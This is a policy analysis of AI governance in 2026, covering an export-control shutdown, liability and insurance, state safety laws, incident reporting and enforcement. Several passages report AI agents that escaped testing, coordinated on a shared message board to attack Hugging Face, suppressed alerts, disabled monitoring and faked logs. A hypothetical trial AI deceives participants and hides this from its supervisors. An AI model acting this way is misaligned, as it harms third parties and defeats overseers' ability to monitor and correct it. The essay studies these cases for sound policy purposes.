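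### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it was withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If Fable 5 was worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the best available substitute, 18 days offline cost them about $500 million. The shutdown was worth about that much if it averted, say, a 1 in 200 chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage, but almost nothing if attackers could get the same help from other public models.

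The restriction also disrupted security work. The organisations using Mythos 5 to repair critical software lost access to it for two weeks, while attackers kept whatever other tools they had. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

The harm to foreign trust in American AI is harder to measure. A Lawfare article argues that the shutdown showed other governments that access to American models can end suddenly. It also notes that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Much of that rise presumably came before June and reflects lower prices, so the shutdown cannot explain most of it, but it did give foreign customers a new reason to keep an alternative ready.

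### Where the same powers would fail

The June letter worked because Anthropic was a known American company, obeyed the law and held the weights on servers it controlled. Even so, Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have come too late.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, which leaves this gap open. A developer could therefore avoid review by releasing its model openly, which nobody can reverse. Foreign models also fall outside the framework in practice, because a Chinese laboratory that serves its model from China is not exporting anything from the United States. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the shutdown.

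The letter restricted internal use only by nationality. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, while its American employees could lawfully keep using the models, whatever the purpose. The voluntary framework's 30-day period runs up to a model's release to outside partners, and officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch instead of early versions. Limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers also did not affect the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach.

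The order could in principle cover small models, because its threshold depends on hacking ability rather than computing power. But a framework restricted to state-of-the-art models would miss a small model that is less advanced but still dangerous.

### A security measure or an unchecked licence

Defenders of the June order can point out that officials had a specific report from a credible company, asked for a voluntary fix first, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had made changes. Officials had no better legal tool. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may reflect a legitimate security concern, or a mistaken or excessive response to one. The Center for American Progress opposes the resulting system but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend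 access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law.

Critics see a licensing system without the usual protections. The government has published no criteria, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none was required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic was also in court against the administration, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

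The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a model while a rival company in which the president's family has invested releases its own. There is no evidence that either has happened. But a company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release has a reason not to complain, and outsiders may never learn of such favoritism if the list of approved customers is secret.

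These two readings can both be true, because officials can act on a real danger through a process that is open to abuse. The stronger objection is to the process. The government has not published the technical evidence needed to judge whether the danger justified the shutdown, so outsiders cannot rule out either favouritism or a sound decision.

### The safeguards critics want

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. These included who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Written public findings would answer most of these questions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive clear power to temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional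 override.

Rasser's proposal, the most detailed, is for a new agency whose leaders would serve fixed terms and which would examine frontier models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse. The response would depend on the danger, so a narrow bypass might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while a severe one could justify suspending access.

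The main advantage of this procedure is that officials could have demanded a new filter while leaving Fable 5 online, and would have had to explain any stricter choice. It might not have brought the model back sooner, since a temporary order could have lasted longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was actually offline. The procedure would also need far more staff. CAISI, which Rasser would build the agency around, has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year. Users would lose more than that in four days without a model worth $10 billion a year to them.

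## Liability for harm

Licences and emergency orders depend on officials who can judge a model before it does harm, whereas liability law leaves that judgment to the developer. If a system injures people or damages property, the victims can sue, so a company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to hold back a dangerous model even without an order.

### Four standards applied to one release

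Suppose a company releases a model after running its industry's usual tests. A criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to disable a hospital's computers. Patients die, and the hospital and the families sue the company for $200 million. Whether the company is liable depends on the legal standard.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The victims have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would have prevented the attack. They would probably lose, because the company ran the usual tests. Following custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable because its tugs lacked working radios, although most tug companies did not supply them. But the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, points out that most of the evidence about what else the developer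 could have done is inside the company.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. A product is defective if it departs from its intended design, has an unreasonably dangerous design, or lacks an adequate warning. In many American states the hospital would have to show that a feasible alternative, such as a better filter, would have made the model safer. It might also have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product, which is unsettled. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) names proof of a defect as a main obstacle, and adds that some risks emerge only after the system is on the market.

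Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm you cause even if you took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. If they also applied it to releasing dangerous AI models, a hospital suing a company over a criminal's use of its model would have to prove only that the model caused the kind of harm that makes releasing such models dangerous. The company could still argue that the criminal, and not the release, was the legal cause.

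A statutory duty of care is a requirement in legislation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. It resembles negligence, but officials may be able to enforce it before anyone is hurt, and the company may have to document its precautions in advance. Whether the hospital could sue over a breach depends on the statute.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The liability standard can determine whether a company releases a model. Suppose a release would earn $400 million in profit but cause $600 million of harm on average, even after the usual tests. An extra month of tests that companies don't usually run would cost $50 million and cut the expected harm to $100 million.

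Under negligence, the company expects to pay no damages because it has met the usual standard of care. It earns $400 million if it releases the model now and $350 million if it tests first, so it releases the model now. Under strict liability, it loses $200 million if it releases now and earns $250 million if it tests first, so it tests. If no further test would help, it keeps the model off the market.

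Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued since 2024 that AI developers should face strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he uses a car accident to illustrate a gap in negligence law. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the car was needlessly large. Likewise, a court would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understood. The gap matters more for AI than for cars because even the best precautions known may not be good enough.

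Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability rewards companies for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence law mostly requires established ones. Strict liability also spares courts from defining reasonable care in a highly technical field.

Critics worry that strict liability would block useful models, because developers do not capture all the benefits of their work. If users in the example gain $1 billion more than they pay, releasing the model immediately is worth $800 million to society even after subtracting the harm, yet the company would lose $200 million. Weil argues that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than make victims bear the losses. This is right in principle, although a government that cannot measure AI's risks will also struggle to measure its benefits.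 Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also make insurance so expensive that the rule hurts the people it is meant to protect.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Every frontier developer whose work contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount, and contracts could not shift the cost to customers. But the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or enough money to pay, and in the largest disasters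 their inability to pay is the bigger problem.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected cost is only $100 million.

A $300 million precaution that removed the risk completely would leave society $700 million better off on average but the company $200 million worse off, so a company that cares only about profit will not buy it. Strict liability makes no difference, because it spares victims from having to prove fault but the company still cannot pay for all the harm. A disaster of $10 trillion would cost the company no more than one of $100 billion.

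Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts would add punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, to cover the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

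This award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be. In the earlier example, the company does not bear $900 million of the expected harm. If the same flaw has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a near miss, the award has to be 50 times $900 million, or $45 billion. The company's total expected cost is then $1 billion, and it will buy the precaution if the precaution also prevents the near miss. An award of just over $10 billion would be enough to change this decision, because the company's expected cost only has to rise by just over $200 million.

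The method fails when near misses are too rare. The company can't pay more than $100 billion in punitive damages either, so it works only if the chance of a near miss is at least 0.9%, or about 1 in 110. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there are only ten, the damages would probably not deter the worst risks.

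Developers might also prevent the near misses and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. A $50 million filter that stops small incidents would save the company $900 million in expected punitive damages, making it a far better buy than the $300 million precaution. Weil accepts that this could happen in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. The suggested solution is to award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A jury would then have to estimate how much a precaution the developer didn't take would have reduced the risk of a hypothetical disaster.

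American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. Legislators could change the first rule but not the second, although judges might be more tolerant of a formula approved by a legislature. Huge payments to a few victims would also look odd. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting part of the money to an AI safety fund.

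### American law at the end of 2026

Congress has not decided who is liable for an AI disaster, so victims have to rely mainly on state law. Some states may limit that liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing a bill that would do so.

California is testing how far older laws reach. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which are conditions that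 harm or endanger the community.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is common, that may explain the failure, but OpenAI could still be held liable, as the tugboat company was.

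The suit is unusual because it concerns a company's internal use of its models. It also shows that courts can apply liability law before another accident happens. If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions for OpenAI's future tests, although judges know less about testing AI than a specialised agency would.

Other plaintiffs are trying several legal theories at once. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, for example from dangerous medical advice, so they will give less guidance on liability for accidents that hurt other people.

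In November four advocacy groups brought the broadest case, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the developers cannot control their systems and that a court must stop them. Private plaintiffs under this California law generally must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups worried mostly about future catastrophes.

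The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would treat AI systems as products, let people sue in federal court and make foreign providers register an agent in the United States. The bill's rules on defective products could make a developer liable even if it took care, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Senators are also negotiating the duty of care that would accompany the power to block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a dispute over how far the bill should go, including concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. If the Secretary alone could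 enforce the duty, it might prevent some harm but would not compensate anyone.

### European law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

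The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

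These rules address much of the difficulty the hospital's patients would face in an American negligence case. They would not help the hospital itself, because only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on the national law of an EU member state. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services.

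### What insurers will cover

A developer can insure against lawsuits, and the insurer may charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to cover it. This works only if courts would make the developer pay, because the insurer faces no claims if nobody can sue the developer. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

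*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that, at the end of 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most AI accidents of the kinds already seen, but not catastrophes. Insurers have since begun to withdraw coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state officials approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were appearing in both general and professional liability policies.

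CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal". An insurer that can't see which models a customer runs, or how carefully, can't charge careless customers more, so it excludes careful ones too. The exclusions may slow the use of AI, but they give companies little reason to choose a safer model. They also mainly affect the businesses that use AI rather than its developers.

Developers also struggle to get enough insurance. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI's total cover is reportedly about $300 million, or 0.03% of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

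Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants governments to require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in assets and a model with a 1-in-100 chance of causing $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but without insurance the start-up's expected loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. If it must buy $20 billion of cover, the premium will be at least $200 million, which it can lower by making the model safer or proving that it already is. If it can't afford the premium, it can't release the model.

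No specialist insurer now sells anything close to that much cover. The start-up would need 400 policies of $50 million each, so a high requirement introduced today would amount to a ban. A lower requirement could still give developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, and many precautions against those accidents, such as better containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. Weil concedes that insurers have little reason to price the most extreme risks accurately, because such a catastrophe would bankrupt them as well. The proposal therefore requires insurers to disclose their assessments, makes them liable for false ones, and keeps some public oversight.

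For larger disasters, Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost, as American nuclear operators do after a serious accident at any reactor. If five developers can each pay $100 billion, the 1-in-1,000 risk described earlier gives them a combined expected liability of $500 million, which is more than the $300 million cost of the precaution. But the company with the flaw would bear only $100 million of that, so the scheme helps only if the other four can discover the flaw and press their rival to fix it. A suitable institution would be the insurer, jointly owned by the developers, proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). It would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents.

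### Defendants who are hidden, abroad or unable to pay

Steve Omohundro thinks liability will fail as AI becomes more capable. In *Regulating AGI*, he argues that more capable systems will be able to break into computers, erase records and hide where they came from. People can also run and alter published models anonymously, and Meta says users have downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Victims have nobody to sue if no one can identify who made or changed the system that harmed them.

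The agents in the Hugging Face attack did not stay anonymous, since Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. But according to Boone, OpenAI later reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A system that can do that might also destroy the records a court would need.

Omohundro proposes a provenance record for every model, stating who created it and how others have changed it:

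1. A cloud provider computes a digital fingerprint of each model produced on its servers and puts it in a signed record.
2. Anyone who modifies the model adds the change to its history.
3. Websites that host software refuse models without a valid record. Social media and email services do the same for AI-generated content, and drone and robot makers for the AI systems that control their machines.

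Omohundro accepts that people with untracked computers will still be able to run whatever they like. The proposal therefore concentrates on the points where a model affects other people. This would make anonymous use less convenient, and it would help honest companies show that a harmful model was not theirs. It would do little against an attacker who breaks into a system whose owner never agreed to check for records. (Omohundro would rather prevent harm through mathematically provable contracts than assign blame for it later.)

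Lawsuits also take years, and a developer may release several generations of models before the first judgment. Weil replies that companies respond to the expectation of paying, so a clear statute can influence them before any trial. That should work for a company that expects to be in business when the judgment comes, but it is less convincing for one that is racing to dominate the market or will probably fail without a quick release.

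Victims must also show what caused their harm. If a terrorist uses a modified version of a published model, the model's original developer might be liable. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer explicitly liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publication. Some routes to harm are too indirect for any court to hold the developer responsible. Weil gives the example of a company whose published model helps competitors catch up, which pushes another laboratory into a careless release.

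A foreign developer can ignore a judgment if it has no assets in the victims' country. The EU reduces this problem by letting victims sue the importer of a foreign product, but a downloaded file may have no importer. A person who runs a small model at home is easier to take to court but probably couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to that person, since it covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run.

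### Judging after the failure

Weil's strongest argument for liability is that courts need less foresight than regulators, because they examine a failure after it has happened. In the clinical trial example, an official reviewing the system before release would have had to anticipate that it would deceive its supervisors, while the jury could examine the messages it sent.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role. They expect it to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation, partly because courts adapt slowly and cannot deal with very large harms. Weil agrees that existing law falls short but thinks regulators would face the same uncertainty earlier and with less evidence.

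That argument is persuasive for compensation. It is less persuasive for punitive damages, because the jury still has to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and people who know about an accident tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Liability also still requires the developer to predict the harm before deciding whether to release the model. This is an advantage when the developer knows its model best, but not when the developer is overconfident. The jury's better knowledge is also no use if a disaster leaves nobody able to sue.

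Courts therefore seem best suited to repeated, moderate accidents, from which developers and insurers can learn. Preventing rare, irreversible disasters requires someone with the power to refuse deployment in advance.

### Whether a certificate should protect a developer from lawsuits

Some legislators want to combine the two approaches by giving certified developers legal protection. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a weaker version in the spring. Under a pilot scheme, the state can approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not give it complete immunity.

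Supporters of immunity see it as a reward for openness. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains their view that companies can be frank with auditors if they do not fear lawsuits, and that auditors may then find a problem before it hurts anyone. The report also discusses schemes that would pay victims quickly without assigning blame.

Weil objects that a liability shield rewards developers only for meeting the standard, not for reducing risk in other ways. Suppose a certified company discovers a flaw that the standard does not mention. The flaw will cause $100 million of harm on average and would cost $10 million to fix. A company that expects to pay damages will fix it, but one with full immunity saves $10 million by doing nothing. Developers that choose and pay their own certifiers will also tend to prefer lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the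 2008 financial crisis.

Even a certificate based on mathematical proof does not justify full protection from liability, because a valid proof can still rest on an incomplete specification or a wrong description of the world. The developer probably chose both, and immunity would remove its reason to improve them.

A certificate should therefore count as evidence of reasonable care, and might protect an honest developer from punitive damages, but it should not cancel the duty to compensate victims. It should lose its effect if the developer hid a known danger or changed the model after certification. Connecticut's approach is closer to this than California's failed bill was, and it leaves certified developers a reason to keep looking for flaws the certifier missed.

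## Inspection, penalties and withdrawal

Courts usually learn of a dangerous system from somebody it has hurt. Officials who enforce a safety law are supposed to act sooner. They must learn that a company has broken a rule, prove it, penalise the company and, if the system is still running, stop it. A company can escape a penalty at any of the first three steps. If officials hear of 40% of breaches, can prove half of those, and win a penalty in half of the cases they can prove, a company that breaks a rule has only a 10% chance of being penalised.

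### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. All three use the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 53 and put their heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million (KPMG, 2026). New York's RAISE Act differed more from SB 53 when the governor signed it in December 2025, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

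Only California's law was in force at the end of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the remaining differences between the state laws concern enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares the deadlines and penalties in California and New York, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini compares who can go to court.

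| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory for large developers |
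| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Officials cannot block a release under any of these laws, so they enforce developers' duties to disclose information and keep their promises. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send the required documents, makes misleading statements about its risks, or departs from its own safety framework. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

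AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the same logic, with companies designing the precautions and disclosing the evidence because they know most about their models, and public bodies checking that evidence. A year after SB 53 passed, California had done little checking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

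California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS, and New York dropped a similar requirement. Illinois therefore became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### How officials learn of a breach

Developers are supposed to report most failures to officials. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

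The threshold depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three states. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, count four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. If a thief copied a developer's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury. The fourth kind, deception by a model, requires no harm. It counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

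Arnold and Llerena thought that the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two conditions, but that the last was the hardest to satisfy because the damage was limited. The evidence of deception grew stronger after the hearing, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must be reported, but officials need the report to decide whether an investigation is necessary.

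Compulsory incident reports can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outside experts cannot examine them.

Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on many more incidents, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, and give officials the power to demand details later. This seems right, because a short notice takes a developer very little work. Officials would have more reports to sort through, and Ziosi lists how to do that among the questions California still has to settle. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

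SB 53's separate duty to report on internal use covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that a developer has made, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a company that does little assessment has little to report. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments, because without them a reporting duty can reward companies for looking less carefully.

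Employees may report what their company wants to hide. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the protection to this group. An engineer outside this group who came across a breach by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Journalists also uncover incidents. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

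### Evaluators inside the companies

Since late 2026, some outside evaluators have had internal access to frontier developers. Anthropic's October post *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

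OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A long delay could make a warning useless if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

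Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, while METR can only report what it finds. The developers also agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so a company could presumably let one lapse if the findings became embarrassing.

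The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how an agreed scope can limit what a regulator learns. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A regulator could learn a lot about the models from these findings, but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

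California may make such access compulsory. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators there want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, saying it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

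### Proving a breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level but OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

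The facts were largely public, so the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised. A company that writes its own rules can leave them vague, and a prosecutor will then struggle to prove that it broke them. Proof is even harder when the facts are not public. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general dependent on press reports, tips and suspicion.

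The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to produce evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

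The FTC can act without a new AI law because it already has power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Such orders can require a company to delete software. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures.

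Anthropic has warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because it would be hard to use against a company that described a dangerous model honestly and had not yet injured anyone.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has powers at all four steps. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

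The Act calls these demands requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to companies that refuse access or supply misleading information.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The proposed postponement of the high-risk rules did not change this date. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

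CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign governments that sign an agreement to protect it, so the US government could learn from the Commission about an accident at an American company.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × F > G, where F is the penalty, p is the chance of having to pay it, and G is what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

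Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a two-week test. Skipping the test would let the company release a model two weeks earlier and make an extra $5 million a day in profit, or $70 million in total. If the chance of punishment is 10%, as in the earlier example, only a penalty above $700 million would deter the company. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $100,000. Even if officials caught the company every time, it would pay $1 million and keep $69 million, so better inspection would not deter it unless the penalty also rose.

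Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

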